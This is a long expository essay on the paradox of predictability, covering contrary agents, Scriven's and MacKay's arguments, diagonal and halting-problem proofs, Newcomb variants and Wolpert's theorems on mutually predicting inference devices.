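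Dorst prefers an explanation based on what laws of nature are. On the "Humean" view, laws summarise everything that ever happens, rather than making events happen. The box's flash is one of those events, so it can make the predictor's guess about the laws wrong. Ismael (2016) discussed an earlier version of the puzzle in *The Paradox of Predictability*, and Dorst defends the Humean answer that she gave in the same book and later abandoned. But the answer works only if there are no facts yet about the future. Dorst accepts that this view of time appears to conflict with some of our best physics, which is a serious drawback.

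### Whether the contradiction needs explaining

In *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, Garrett and Joaquin (2021) argue that we can resolve the puzzle without denying that natural oracles are possible. Their example involves neither an oracle nor determinism. Suppose I say that I correctly predict you will have eggs for breakfast tomorrow, and that hearing this will make you choose not to have eggs. We can see without any physics that I have contradicted myself.

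Garrett and Joaquin also describe a being that makes no calculations but receives information from the future. If it has to tell the box what the box will do, the same contradiction arises. Ismael's point about missing data doesn't apply to this being, because it deduces nothing from the past. They are right that the logical point is enough to settle whether a set-up is coherent. Ismael's argument is still useful for working out which part of an incoherent description would fail in a world like ours.

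Dorst agrees that an explanation may not be necessary but thinks we should want one. In Dorst's example, Avi guesses the laws and the complete state of the universe at some past time. Her jealous colleague Trey plans to work out what her guess implies about a contrary box, then feed the answer into the box. If Trey succeeds, Avi's guess must have been wrong, whatever it was. Dorst finds it very strange that Trey's plans should be evidence about the distant past, and that they give Avi a reason to be nice to him.

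It is less strange if the world is deterministic, because Trey's plans are then effects of that past. If Avi's guess is correct, the past she describes must lead Trey to give up, miscalculate or fail in some other way. Signs that he will succeed are therefore evidence against her guess, just as a fossil can be evidence against a theory about dinosaurs.

### A demon outside the world

None of this affects a demon that watches from outside and sends nothing in. It can know the state of the whole universe and know that it has left nothing out. Rummens and Cuypers compare the two kinds of predictor by counting equations. For a predictor inside the world, there are two unknowns, its forecast and the agent's act, and two equations that determine them from the universe's initial state. Requiring the forecast to match the act adds a third equation, which may not hold. An outside demon's forecast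 is a third unknown, so the demon can set it equal to the act. In the example with the default, the demon foresees that the inside predictor will say "red" and that the box will flash green.

The box can't defy the outside demon either. The demon's forecast always matches what the box does, so to defy it the box would have to do the opposite of what it does. But if the demon tells the box its forecast, that message is an event in the world, and the original contradiction returns. Rummens later suggested dropping the idea of an external predictor because it is unclear what powers such a being has. To decide whether the set-up is coherent, however, we only need to know whether any information from the forecast reaches the agent.

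The philosopher Victor Gijsbers doubts that being outside the world is enough. According to Takács, Gijsbers argues that a demon that calculates its forecasts must use some algorithm, and an agent inside the world might be able to run the same algorithm and do the opposite of what it predicts. Gijsbers traces the whole problem to Turing's proof about the halting problem. Rummens replies that some examples involve nothing undecidable. That is true of the red and green box, because we can work out everything that happens once there is a default forecast. Gijsbers's argument applies to a different set-up, such as Scriven's, in which the agent computes the forecast instead of hearing it.

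### MacKay's argument

Donald MacKay, a British brain scientist, used the effect of hearing a forecast to argue that free choice is compatible with a brain as mechanical as clockwork. He told a Christian audience that they did not need to prove that the brain disobeys physical laws.

Suppose Anna examines Ben's brain without disturbing it and correctly calculates that he will order coffee. An onlooker would be right to believe her forecast. But if Ben hears the forecast and believes it, his new belief changes his brain. The forecast may then no longer be correct, because Anna calculated what Ben would do without hearing it.

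Anna could make a second forecast that accounts for the effect of Ben believing it. It would be correct if he believed it. If he doesn't, his brain isn't in the state the forecast is based on, so he makes no mistake by rejecting it. MacKay concludes that no forecast of Ben's choice has a claim to his "unconditional assent", as The Grice Club (2011), a philosophy blog, puts it. Ben would have to be correct to believe such a forecast and mistaken to disbelieve it. MacKay therefore calls the choice "logically indeterminate" for Ben, even though Anna can foresee it.

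The argument is strong for a complete description of Ben's brain, since the description has to include whether he believes it, but weaker for a prediction of what he orders. If Ben will order coffee whatever anyone tells him, he is right to believe that he will order coffee and wrong to disbelieve it. MacKay's conclusion applies only to choices that depend on what the agent believes about the forecast. Takács's argument that people can never predict their own decisions has the same gap. Takács imagines a man called Peter reading his own forecast on a monitor, which changes his brain, but that change doesn't have to alter his decision.

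Rummens and Cuypers object that MacKay counts a prediction as true only if it would remain true whether or not the agent heard and believed it. By that standard, even Anna's successful forecast about the coffee wasn't true, which is implausible. They also deny that being unpredictable in this way makes someone free, since the red and green box is equally hard to predict when it receives the prediction. MacKay's argument does show that a forecast can be correct even though the agent would not be right to accept it.

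Conditional predictions avoid this difficulty. Anna might know that Ben will order coffee if nobody tells him anything, tea if someone tells him he will order coffee, and coffee if someone tells him he will order tea. All three predictions can be correct together. She can use the first to forecast his order correctly, as long as she keeps the forecast from him.

### Sealed envelopes and encrypted predictions

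Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, thinks philosophers make too much of the fact that telling someone a prediction can falsify it. Alice can write down what Bob will do, seal it in an envelope and let him open it afterwards. She can also send him an encrypted prediction before he acts and give him the key afterwards, provided the encryption stops Bob from reading the message early and Alice from changing it later. If Alice could do this reliably, Aaronson expects it would change Bob's view of himself as much as hearing the predictions in advance would. She would need only slightly more computing power than Bob.

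If the forecast is sealed, as in Newcomb's problem, Bob can't react to it, so the set-up is consistent. Even a contrary agent is then predictable, provided the set-up specifies what the agent does when it hears no forecast.

Aaronson once wrote a program in which people pressed G or H in any order they liked. It predicted each key from simple patterns in what they had typed before, and was right about 70 percent of the time because people are bad at behaving randomly. If it had displayed each prediction before the person pressed a key, a user could have reduced its score to zero by always pressing the other key.

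A sealed prediction can still reach the agent indirectly. Rummens points out that a predictor who acts on secret knowledge may leave clues that reveal the forecast to the agent. If the agents have unlimited computing power, no encryption scheme can both stop Bob from reading the message early and stop Alice from changing it later, so a physical envelope would be better for them.

Sealing also doesn't help Anna and Ben, whose coins led to a contradiction although neither of them announced a forecast.

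### Quantum states that cannot be copied

Aaronson is more interested in whether Alice could collect the information she needs about Bob. According to the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, no process can perfectly copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. Measuring the state usually disturbs it and gives only partial information about it. If Bob's choices depend on such states in his brain, Alice may be unable to get the information she needs without changing or destroying him. She could then be unable to predict his choices reliably, even if she kept her prediction sealed.

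Aaronson is looking for a stronger kind of unpredictability than ordinary quantum randomness. We can't predict when a radioactive atom will decay, but we can calculate the probabilities very accurately. He suggests that some choices might not even have known probabilities, because they depend on quantum states that date back to the start of the universe and that nobody can measure well enough. He doesn't claim that this is true, and says he remains sceptical of the wider picture. He thinks known physics allows brains to be unpredictable in this way but doesn't require it, and that we don't know whether ours are. If outside observers could predict brains as well as they can predict a computer with a random-number generator, his suggestion would be wrong.

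This obstacle is physical, so it doesn't make a perfect predictor incoherent. It also depends on the agent. Uncopyable states might make a person's choices impossible to predict, but the red and green box would still be predictable, because its behaviour depends only on an ordinary switch that anyone can inspect.

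## When the agent works out the prediction for itself

Sealing a forecast doesn't help if the agent can work it out. Michael Scriven built an argument on this possibility in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965). He calls a person "contrapredictive" if proving a predictor wrong matters more to them than any difference between their options. Suppose Ben values coffee at $3 and tea at $2. He is contrapredictive if surprising Anna is worth more than $1 to him, because he will then choose tea if she predicts coffee.

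Scriven also assumes that Ben is rational, knows exactly what information Anna has about him, and can work out everything that follows from it before he has to order. Anna keeps her forecast secret. If her information implies that Ben will order coffee, Ben reaches the same conclusion and orders tea. So her information either contains a mistake or implies no forecast of his order. Scriven thinks this is worse for Anna than having a forecast she can't announce, because she can't derive a correct forecast even if she keeps it secret.

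Ben could also evade Anna by choosing at random. She would then be right half the time if there were two drinks on the menu, and one time in a hundred if there were a hundred. But Ben doesn't need chance if he repeats her calculation, so the argument is supposed to hold even in a deterministic world, and for a computer with the same motives.

One objection is that a third person, Carla, could predict Ben by working out Anna's forecast and reversing it. This works if Ben has only two drinks to choose from, unless he also wants to defy Carla and can repeat her calculation. If he has a hundred, Carla can rule out only the drink Anna forecast. Scriven admits that the number of predictors Ben can defy is at most one less than the number of his options. For example, if he must choose coffee or tea, and Anna forecasts coffee while Carla forecasts tea, one of them will be right.

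Scriven applies the result to gods and concludes that, under certain conditions, there can be at most one omniscient god. The conclusion follows only if one of the gods wants to defy the other. A set-up with two omniscient gods is consistent if each is content to do what the other foresees, just as it is with two people who both want their coins to match.

### Whether both can finish

Lewis and Richardson found a gap in the argument in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966). Scriven gives Ben enough time to finish his calculation. But Anna's failure is interesting only if she had enough time too, since otherwise she might have succeeded with a faster computer. The amount each of them has to calculate depends on how much the other does. Anna has to follow Ben's deliberation to its end, including the part where he repeats her work, and Ben has to repeat all of Anna's work, including the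 part about him.

Suppose each needs an hour more than the other uses. If Ben uses five hours, Anna needs six, but if Anna uses six, Ben needs seven. No pair of numbers is enough for both. Scriven assumed without saying so that some pair would be, and Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise. Without it, the result depends on who finishes:

| | Ben finishes | Ben doesn't finish |
|---|---|---|
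| Anna finishes | Possible only if the premise is true | Anna predicts him correctly |
| Anna doesn't finish | Anna can only guess, and Ben can defy the guess if he works it out | Anna guesses, and may be right by luck |

The premise would still fail if Anna had a shortcut. If she could reach the correct forecast in half the time Ben has, Ben could use the same shortcut, learn the forecast and defy it, so it wouldn't be correct. Working out a forecast and then reversing it wouldn't help Anna either, because Ben would repeat the reversal and defy her final forecast.

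Lewis and Richardson think ordinary language such as "Both can do enough calculation to finish" hides the problem. The sentence may mean that for any Ben there could be an Anna with enough time to predict him, and for any Anna there could be a Ben with enough time to evade her. They accept both claims. But it doesn't follow that both can finish when they face each other or, as Scriven wanted to prove, that some Ben could evade every possible Anna.

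Scriven could give Ben unlimited time and let him put off his order until he has finished calculating. But then Anna could have unlimited time too. If either finished, the other could eventually finish as well, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. So if the premise is false, both calculate forever and Ben never orders a drink.

I. J. Good also thought that speed mattered, and wrote a three-page paper about it in 1971, which PhilArchive lists as *Free will and speed of computation*. When there is a deadline, speed determines how much each side can calculate, so whether Ben is predictable depends on Anna's computer as well as his own.

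Anna can't succeed by being faster than everyone. In *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, Calude, Campbell and colleagues (2008) suppose that a universal computer, which can run any program, could reproduce the result of every computation in less time than the original took. For any result the computer can produce, there is a fastest program that produces it. If that program takes 100 steps, the computer should be able to produce the same result in fewer than 100, which is a contradiction because no program is faster. Every universal predictor is therefore too slow for some tasks, including some predictions of itself.

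Calude and colleagues quote the physicist Roger Penrose's worry that, if computable laws fixed the whole history of the universe, a person could in principle calculate their own next act and then do something else. Penrose suggested that the laws might not be computable. The argument about speed allows a less drastic answer, that the laws are computable but the calculation may finish too late. Calude and colleagues connect this with a remark by the logician Kurt Gödel, who thought that a complete theory of human behaviour could exist but that no "mischievous person" would ever learn it.

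### The diagonal program

The dispute becomes more precise if Anna and Ben are programs. Suppose *H* is a universal predictor. It reads the text of any program and any input, and always reports correctly whether that run will stop or continue forever. We can then write a second program, *D*, which reads the text of a program and does the following:

1. It uses *H* to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
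2. If *H* reports that it would stop, *D* goes into an endless loop.
3. If *H* reports that it would run forever, *D* stops.

When we give *D* its own text, *D* runs forever if *H* reports that this run will stop, and stops if *H* reports that it will run forever. *H* is wrong either way. Since *D* is easy to write once we have *H*, no such *H* exists. Svozil's *Physical Unknowables* gives this version of Turing's argument about the halting problem. It is a diagonal argument, a proof that builds a case which does the opposite of whatever a supposed universal predictor predicts about it.

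Like Scriven's Ben, *D* is a contrary agent that computes its own forecast, but this proof has no hidden premise about time. We assumed that *H* always finishes, and *D* can wait for it because *D* has no deadline. In effect, the proof assumes that both can finish and derives a contradiction. It supports Lewis and Richardson in rejecting the Compatibility Premise.

A predictor could instead sometimes give no answer. If it never gives a false answer, it can never answer about *D*, and *D* runs forever waiting. We can see from outside that *D* never stops, but the predictor can't report this without making it false. Scriven reached the same two possibilities for Anna: a false forecast or no forecast.

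### How a program can contain its own text

*D* needs someone to supply its text. A contrary program can also do without any input, because a program can reconstruct its own text while it runs. One way is to start with a template that has a gap in it:

*Let t be [gap]. Fill the gap in t with a quotation of t. Run the predictor on the result, and do the opposite of what it forecasts.*

Filling the gap with a quotation of the whole template completes the program. When the program runs, *t* is the template, so filling the gap in *t* with a quotation of *t* produces the exact text of the finished program. The predictor receives that text, and the program then does something other than what the predictor forecasts.

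By Kleene's recursion theorem, for any computable rule *h* that turns the text of one program into the text of another, there is a program *e* that behaves exactly as *h*(*e*) does. To get a contrary program, let *h*(*p*) be the program "run the predictor on *p* and do the opposite". Then *e* runs the predictor on its own text and does the opposite. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) uses the theorem to construct adversarial test cases for any automatic procedure that decides whether to replace one AI agent with another.

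People are in a different position, because nobody has given them their own text. Calude and colleagues report that the mathematician John von Neumann distinguished between a description that a system receives from outside and one that it gets by inspecting itself. A finite system can contain a complete description of itself that it received from outside, but in general it can't produce one by inspecting itself. So the theorem doesn't show that a person like Ben could know enough about himself to repeat Anna's calculation.

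### What a program can still predict

The diagonal argument rules out a single program that correctly predicts, for every program, whether it stops, but it doesn't rule out a correct predictor for a particular program. For any given run, either a predictor that always answers "it stops" or one that always answers "it runs forever" is right, although we may not know which.

A predictor can also copy a program and run the copy. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) says this would be easy to do to an AI playing Newcomb's problem on an ordinary digital computer, because such computers are designed to let us duplicate their state, but it suggests that simulations of some human players would have a significant chance of choosing differently from the originals. The AI's copy has to finish before the predictor fills the box, which may be impossible if the AI spends its time running the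 predictor.

One program can predict all programs that have a time limit, provided that it has more time than they do. To find out whether a program will print 1 within a million steps, the predictor runs it for a million steps. This takes the predictor more than a million steps, because it also has to keep track of the run. A contrary program that runs this predictor on itself therefore reaches its own limit before it gets a prediction, and the predictor correctly reports that it hasn't printed 1.

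A faster predictor, such as one that needed only half a million steps for every program, would fail because a contrary program could run it, reverse its answer and still finish within the million steps.

Unlimited programs are harder because no method can compute how long to wait. Svozil points out that if we could compute the longest time any program of a given length runs before stopping, we could solve the halting problem by waiting slightly longer than that. But this maximum grows faster than any computable function of the program's length. Each step of a program may be easy to calculate even when no general method can determine whether the program will ever stop.

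### Two no-prediction theorems from 2026

In *Fixed Points, a Predictor-Impossibility Theorem, and Applications* (July 2026), Altman considers an endless list of machines, one for each "stage". Each machine accepts or rejects each string of 0s and 1s of a certain length. The length is 2 at stage 1, 4 at stage 2, 16 at stage 3, and so on, each being 2 to the power of the previous one. If a machine accepts at least one string, its "stage language" is the set of strings it rejects. Otherwise, its stage language is empty.

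A "predictor family" is a computable rule that takes the number of any stage and returns a program that accepts exactly the strings in that stage's language. The theorem rules out only families that have to be right at every stage, with no limit on how long they take.

For the proof, we assume that such a predictor exists and change it to accept the string of all zeros at every stage. By Kleene's theorem, there should be a stage whose own machine behaves like the changed predictor for that stage. This machine accepts the string of zeros, so its stage language is the set of strings it rejects. The original predictor accepts exactly the strings in that language. But the machine agrees with the original predictor on every string other than all zeros, so it accepts each of those strings exactly when it rejects it, which is a contradiction.

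But the theorem conflicts with the paper's own assumptions. Altman assumes that every machine finishes on every string at its stage, and each stage has finitely many strings. Stage 1 has only four: 00, 01, 10 and 11. A predictor can run the machine on all four and list the ones it rejects. If the machine accepts only 00, the stage language is 01, 10 and 11. This method works at every stage, although it quickly becomes impractical, since stage 4 has 2 to the power of 65,536 strings.

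The mistake is in the use of Kleene's theorem. With this simple predictor, the machine from the theorem would run the predictor, which would run the machine, and so on forever. The machine can't be on Altman's list because the list excludes machines that never finish.

The August rewrite, Altman's (2026) *A Predictor-Impossibility Theorem and Applications*, drops Kleene's theorem from the main proof and gives each machine a time limit. The stage language is now the set of strings that the machine doesn't accept in time, leaving out one special string. The new theorem covers only one predictor at each stage, the stage's own machine, and shows that it can't accept exactly its own stage language. This is true only because no machine accepts exactly the strings that it doesn't accept. A different machine with more time can still get the language right.

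The rewrite nevertheless concludes that no predictor family exists. Both versions use this conclusion in a supposed proof that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Neither conclusion follows, and the papers establish no limit on prediction beyond what the diagonal argument already shows.

The other theorem is sound and more useful. In *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*, Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues (2026) consider programs that read the description of a laboratory experiment and forecast its result. The theorem covers deterministic predictors that finish on every description within a declared time limit. It also requires that, during a single run of an experiment, the laboratory equipment can run the predictor on a description it receives and use the forecast to change a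 setting before recording the result.

Under these conditions, for every predictor *A* there is an experiment *C* that *A* gets wrong. If *A*(*C*) is the first bit of the forecast, 0 or 1, and *X* is the first bit of the recorded result, then

*X* = 1 − *A*(*C*).

Kleene's theorem guarantees that the experiment can contain its own description. Its controller runs *A* on that description, then makes the equipment record the opposite of *A*'s forecast.

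Wani and colleagues describe a version with a single photon. The photon enters an interferometer, a device that splits light between two paths and then recombines it. The phase of the light on one path determines which of two detectors clicks. If *A* forecasts the first detector, the controller picks the setting that sends the photon to the second, and vice versa. The photon's path has to be long enough for the controller to run *A* and adjust the phase before the photon reaches the point where the phase is set. The argument doesn't depend on quantum randomness, and an ordinary computer could produce the same contradiction.

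The theorem adds explicit limits on time and size to the older argument. If *A*'s time limit is a polynomial function of the length of its code, so are the size and duration of the experiment that defeats it. The experiment takes longer than *A*'s time limit, so *A* can't simulate it to the end. A second predictor with more time could forecast the result by running *A* and reversing its answer. Lewis and Richardson would have no objection to this theorem, because it gives each predictor its own contrary experiment and doesn't claim that one experiment defeats them all.

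It is also a worst-case result. A predictor could be right about every experiment a laboratory wants to do and still fail on one designed to make its prediction wrong.

Wani and colleagues argue that random choices wouldn't make the predictor correct, because the experiment reverses whatever forecast it obtains. They are right about the forecast made during the run. But if someone runs the predictor separately, outside the experiment, its random choices may come out differently. A predictor that tosses a fair coin would then be right half the time. A deterministic predictor would still always be wrong, because every copy gives the same answer.

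To prevent the contradiction, Wani and colleagues propose a "Gödel-safe" design, in which nothing computed from the description of the current experiment can affect its result during the same run. The forecast can still be logged or guide later experiments, and measurements can control the equipment as usual. This in effect seals the forecast during the run, but it also rules out some useful kinds of self-adjusting equipment. They say that existing systems for real-time quantum error correction already satisfy the condition, because these systems react to measurements without analysing their own programs.

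### When Newcomb's player can simulate the predictor

The player in Newcomb's problem isn't trying to defy the predictor, but can still lose money by being able to work out the prediction. In a version called "agent simulates predictor", described by the researcher Gary Drescher, the player has so much more computing power than the predictor that it can simulate the predictor in full. The predictor relies on a general understanding of how the player makes decisions and how much the player can compute.

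Suppose the player rates each act by the consequences it can deduce. If it can't simulate the predictor, it might reason that one-boxing leads to a forecast of one-boxing, and so to the million. If it can, it first calculates the forecast and then treats the contents of the opaque box as settled. It takes both boxes because that pays $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty.

The predictor can foresee this without simulating anything. It only needs to know that the player will calculate the contents and then take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The player correctly deduces that the box is empty and leaves with $1,000, which is $999,000 less than it would have won without the extra computing power.

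This set-up passes the fixed-point test. The player takes both boxes whatever it deduces, so its rule is constant and exactly one outcome is consistent. In that outcome, each side predicts the other correctly. The set-up is a problem for theories that recommend one-boxing, because the ability to simulate the predictor leads the player to take both boxes. Causal decision theory avoids this problem because it recommends two-boxing with or without the simulation.

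*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* presents a formal model by Vladimir Slepnev in which a player and a predictor both search for proofs. One uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. The other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true. The player looks for a proof that one of its acts leads to $1,001,000, then tries $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0 in turn, and takes the first act for which it finds a proof.

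In one version, the predictor can search all proofs in Peano arithmetic, while the player can search only ZFC proofs up to some large maximum length. The player can prove that the predictor will prove it one-boxes if and only if it does one-box. It can therefore prove that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000, so it one-boxes, and the predictor fills the box.

In the other version, the player and the predictor swap methods, so the player has unlimited searches but weaker axioms. It can work out what the predictor does, but can't prove that the predictor's reasoning is reliable. If the predictor forecast one-boxing, the player would find a proof that two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and take both boxes. If the predictor forecast two-boxing, the player would find a proof that two-boxing pays $1,000 and no proof that any act pays more, so it would again take both. The predictor can prove all this, so it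 leaves the box empty.

The player with less computing power wins the million because it knows that the forecast will be correct. One commenter on the post suggested that two-boxing might be right for the other player, since it has no proof that the predictor's axioms are consistent. This defence is reasonable for the player in the model but weaker for a player who knows that the predictor is infallible. Such a player faces a different difficulty, because it can deduce its own choice from the forecast before it has compared its options.

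### Keeping a decision unpredictable for a set number of steps

In logic, "if *A*, then *B*" is true whenever *A* is false. If the player is going to two-box, then "if I one-box, I get $0" is true, and so is "if I one-box, I get a billion dollars". Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, discusses how this can mislead a player that chooses by searching for proofs. Suppose the player first finds proofs that one-boxing leads to $0 and two-boxing leads to $1,000. It then two-boxes, and this choice makes the statement about one-boxing true.

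Nesov's remedy is a "diagonal step". Before choosing, the player spends a set number of steps searching for a proof of what it will do. If it finds one, it does the opposite. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, the player will never find such a proof, because it would then make the proven statement false. The player therefore can't predict its own decision within that number of steps.

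The number of steps has to be large enough to rule out misleading proofs. Suppose the useful proofs, that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000 and two-boxing leads to $1,000, each have length at most *L*. Suppose there were also a proof of length at most *L* that one-boxing leads to $0. One-boxing can't lead to both $1,000,000 and $0, so combining the two proofs would give a proof, only slightly longer than 2*L*, that the player won't one-box. If the diagonal step covers proofs of that length, the player would find this proof and one-box, making its conclusion false. So the misleading proof can't exist.

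A commenter, endoself, objected that covering longer proofs changes the player's program, which might make the useful proofs longer too. Nesov agreed that this could happen for some programs. The method needs a limit on the useful proofs' length that still holds after the program changes.

Nesov proposed a similar step for the player that can simulate its predictor, this time applied to the predictor's forecast. The predictor tries to prove that the player one-boxes, and forecasts two-boxing if it fails. The player spends a limited number of steps looking for a proof that the forecast is one-boxing, and two-boxes if it finds one. The player can't find such a proof within those steps, because the predictor forecasts one-boxing only when it has proved that the player will one-box.

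The player may still be able to prove that if it one-boxes, the predictor will have forecast one-boxing. That is enough to show that one-boxing leads to the million, so the player can choose before it simulates the predictor. Programs that cooperate by proof also rely on such conditional statements.

Wei Dai objected that a complete run of the predictor is itself a proof of its prediction, so a player that searches through enough proofs must eventually find it. Nesov replied that the player decides long before then, because the protected number of steps is very small compared with the number it could take. The proposal therefore works only if a proof of the conditional statement is much shorter than a full simulation of the predictor, and if the weak predictor can prove that the player will one-box. Nesov didn't establish either condition, and listed proving that both sides would settle on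 one-boxing as an open problem.

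## Wolpert's theorem on two independent predictors

The diagonal argument applies to predictors that are programs. David Wolpert, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, proved a limit that also covers predictors more powerful than any program. Suppose two predictors are independent, meaning that the choice of set-up for one never restricts the choice for the other. Then they can't both be guaranteed to answer every question about each other correctly. The proof is three lines long and uses no physics, but the theorem excludes fewer set-ups than it seems to.

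### Inference devices

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, gives a single model for anything that predicts, observes or remembers. Let *U* be the set of all complete histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An inference device is a pair of functions (*X*, *Y*) on *U*. For each history *u*, *X*(*u*) is the device's setting and *Y*(*u*) is its conclusion, 1 for "yes" or −1 for "no". Each conclusion must occur in at least one history. The definition places no conditions on how the device works, how fast it is or when it reaches its conclusion.

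Suppose Anna has a device that predicts whether Ben will order coffee or tea. Its setting includes any data it uses and the question Anna asks it. In the simplest version there are four histories:

| Anna's question | Ben's order | Device's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Will it be coffee? | Coffee | Yes |
| Will it be coffee? | Tea | No |
| Will it be tea? | Coffee | No |
| Will it be tea? | Tea | Yes |

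Whichever question Anna asks, the conclusion is right. Wolpert calls this weak inference. The target can be any feature Γ of the history that has at least two possible values. A device weakly infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setting *x* such that in every history with *X*(*u*) = *x*,

*Y*(*u*) = 1 if Γ(*u*) = γ, and *Y*(*u*) = −1 if not.

A device infers a target if, for every question of the form "Does the target have this value?", the device has a setting that guarantees the right answer. One device infers another if it infers the other's conclusion.

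### Why no device infers itself

Suppose the target is the device's own conclusion. There are two questions to answer. "Is your conclusion yes?" is easy, because either answer is true. "Is your conclusion no?" requires a setting that guarantees

*Y*(*u*) = −*Y*(*u*),

and neither 1 nor −1 satisfies this. So no device infers its own conclusion, and for every device there is at least one target it doesn't infer. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, calls this the first "Laplace's demon theorem". As Scientific American points out, the proof relies on a variant of the liar's paradox, the puzzle about a sentence that declares itself false.

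A question that the demon must get wrong can look like an ordinary question about the future. Suppose the universe is deterministic and a demon inside it has to answer by 11:59. We take every state the universe could be in at 11:59 with the demon answering "yes", and use the laws to list the states that these would lead to at noon. Before 11:59, we ask the demon whether the universe's state at noon will be missing from this list. If it answers "yes", the state will be on the list, so the answer is wrong. If it answers "no", the state will be missing from the list, provided that the laws never lead two different states to the same later state, so that answer is wrong too.

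Wolpert considers a case in which Laplace builds a second demon for the questions that defeat the first, and an overseer to choose between them. This doesn't help, because we can treat the demons and overseer as one device and ask about its conclusion. The result also holds if the demon's input already contains the correct answer, or if the demon answers after the event. *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) attributes the failure of perfect prediction to unavailable laws, unavailable data and calculations that nobody can shorten. It raises the question of whether any of these would yield an impossibility theorem, but Wolpert's theorem doesn't depend on them.

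However, a demon that we ask "Will you answer no?" may still know that it is about to answer "yes", like the demon that has to announce a forecast to the red and green box. Wolpert wants *Y* to include everything the device concludes, so we might count this private thought as the conclusion instead. The device would then get a question about that thought wrong in the same way. Whatever we count as the device's answer, the device will get some question about that answer wrong, but this doesn't show that there is any fact the device cannot know.

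### Two devices that predict each other

Another device may be able to answer the question that a device can't answer about itself. For example, Anna's device could infer the conclusion of Ben's device. But can Ben's device also infer the conclusion of Anna's?

Two devices are independent, or "distinguishable" in Wolpert's terms, if every combination of their settings occurs in at least one history. Independence is compatible with determinism because the past can fix both settings in each history, as long as the laws allow enough different pasts to produce every combination.

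Wolpert proved in his Theorem 1 that no two independent devices weakly infer each other. To prove this, let Anna's device be (*X*₁, *Y*₁) and Ben's be (*X*₂, *Y*₂), and suppose each weakly infers the other.

1. Anna's device has a setting for the question "Is Ben's conclusion yes?". In every history with this setting, *Y*₁ = *Y*₂.
2. Ben's device has a setting for the question "Is Anna's conclusion no?". In every history with this setting, *Y*₂ = −*Y*₁.
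3. Because the devices are independent, some history contains both settings. In that history *Y*₁ = *Y*₂ = −*Y*₁, which is impossible.

In the smallest example, each device has two settings. On setting 1 it answers whether the other device's conclusion is "yes", and on setting 2 whether it is "no".

| | Ben's device on setting 1: *Y*₂ = *Y*₁ | Ben's device on setting 2: *Y*₂ = −*Y*₁ |
|---|---|---|
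| Anna's device on setting 1: *Y*₁ = *Y*₂ | Both "yes" or both "no" | Contradiction |
| Anna's device on setting 2: *Y*₁ = −*Y*₂ | Contradiction | One "yes", one "no" |

Setting 1 is the rule "copy" and setting 2 is "oppose", so these four cells match the copy and oppose cells in the table of sixteen cases. In that table, each agent had one fixed rule. Here, a device needs both rules to infer another device, and independence means that every pair of rules must be possible, including the two contradictory pairs.

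Two devices with more settings still can't infer each other. We can draw a table with a row for each setting of Anna's device and a column for each setting of Ben's, and write in each cell whether the two conclusions are the same or different. For Anna's device to infer Ben's, one row must contain only "same" and another only "different". For Ben's device to infer Anna's, there must be one column of each kind. But the "same" row crosses the "different" column, and the conclusions in that cell can't be both the same and different. Wolpert makes this point with a grid of purple and yellow particles whose spins point up or down.

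### When the settings are linked

The two devices can infer each other if only the two consistent cells can occur. Suppose a single switch controls both devices, so both are on setting 1 or both are on setting 2. There are then four histories. With the switch on 1, both devices conclude "yes" or both conclude "no". With the switch on 2, the first concludes "yes" and the second "no", or the reverse. Each device is right in all four histories, and each can answer both questions about the other. Wolpert proves that whenever each device's setting can determine the other's in this way, either both devices infer each other or neither does.

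The link between the devices can be much weaker than a shared switch. If each has 10 settings, mutual inference requires only two of the 100 combinations to be impossible, those in which one device is set to the question "Is the other's conclusion yes?" and the other to "Is the other's conclusion no?". So anyone who uses Theorem 1 to show that a case is contradictory has to check that the description allows those two combinations. It isn't enough that the predictors are separate objects or that people can usually adjust them separately.

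With three devices, independence between each pair isn't enough to produce a contradiction. Suppose Anna's device predicts Ben's, Ben's predicts Carla's, and Carla's predicts Anna's. Suppose also that the only possible histories are those in which an even number of the devices are on setting 2. Any two of the people can then choose their settings freely, and the third person's setting follows from theirs. Yet all three devices can be infallible, because a loop with an even number of reversals is consistent. Wolpert proves that such loops exist, but that they are impossible if every combination of settings can occur.

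### Strong inference

Weak inference requires one device to be right about a second device's conclusion only in the histories where the first has a suitable setting. Strong inference also requires the first device to work out what the second would conclude on each of the second's settings. The first device strongly infers the second if, for every setting of the second and each question about its conclusion, the first has a setting that both puts the second on that setting and guarantees the right answer.

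Wolpert gives an example in which a predictor controls the thing it predicts. One device forecasts the weather from current conditions. To test whether a second device can emulate it, we feed the first device conditions of our choice and check that the second correctly predicts its forecast. If we count our choice of conditions as part of the second device's setting, the second device strongly infers the first.

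According to Wolpert's Theorem 3, no two devices strongly infer each other, whether or not they are independent. Suppose Anna's and Ben's devices did.

1. Choose any setting *a* of Anna's device. Ben's device has a setting *b* that puts Anna's on *a* and guarantees *Y*₂ = −*Y*₁.
2. Anna's device has a setting *c* that puts Ben's on *b* and guarantees *Y*₁ = *Y*₂.
3. If Anna's device is on *c*, then Ben's is on *b*, so *Y*₁ = *Y*₂ and *Y*₂ = −*Y*₁. This is impossible.

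Some history must contain the contradictory pair of settings here because each device can set the other, whereas in Theorem 1 this follows from independence. The two devices with a shared switch avoid the contradiction because neither strongly infers the other. If Ben's device is on setting 1, so is Anna's, and Anna's then cannot answer whether Ben's conclusion is "no".

Strong inference is transitive, so if Anna's device strongly infers Ben's and Ben's strongly infers Carla's, then Anna's strongly infers Carla's. A ring of devices in which each strongly infers the next is therefore impossible at any length, unlike the ring of three above.

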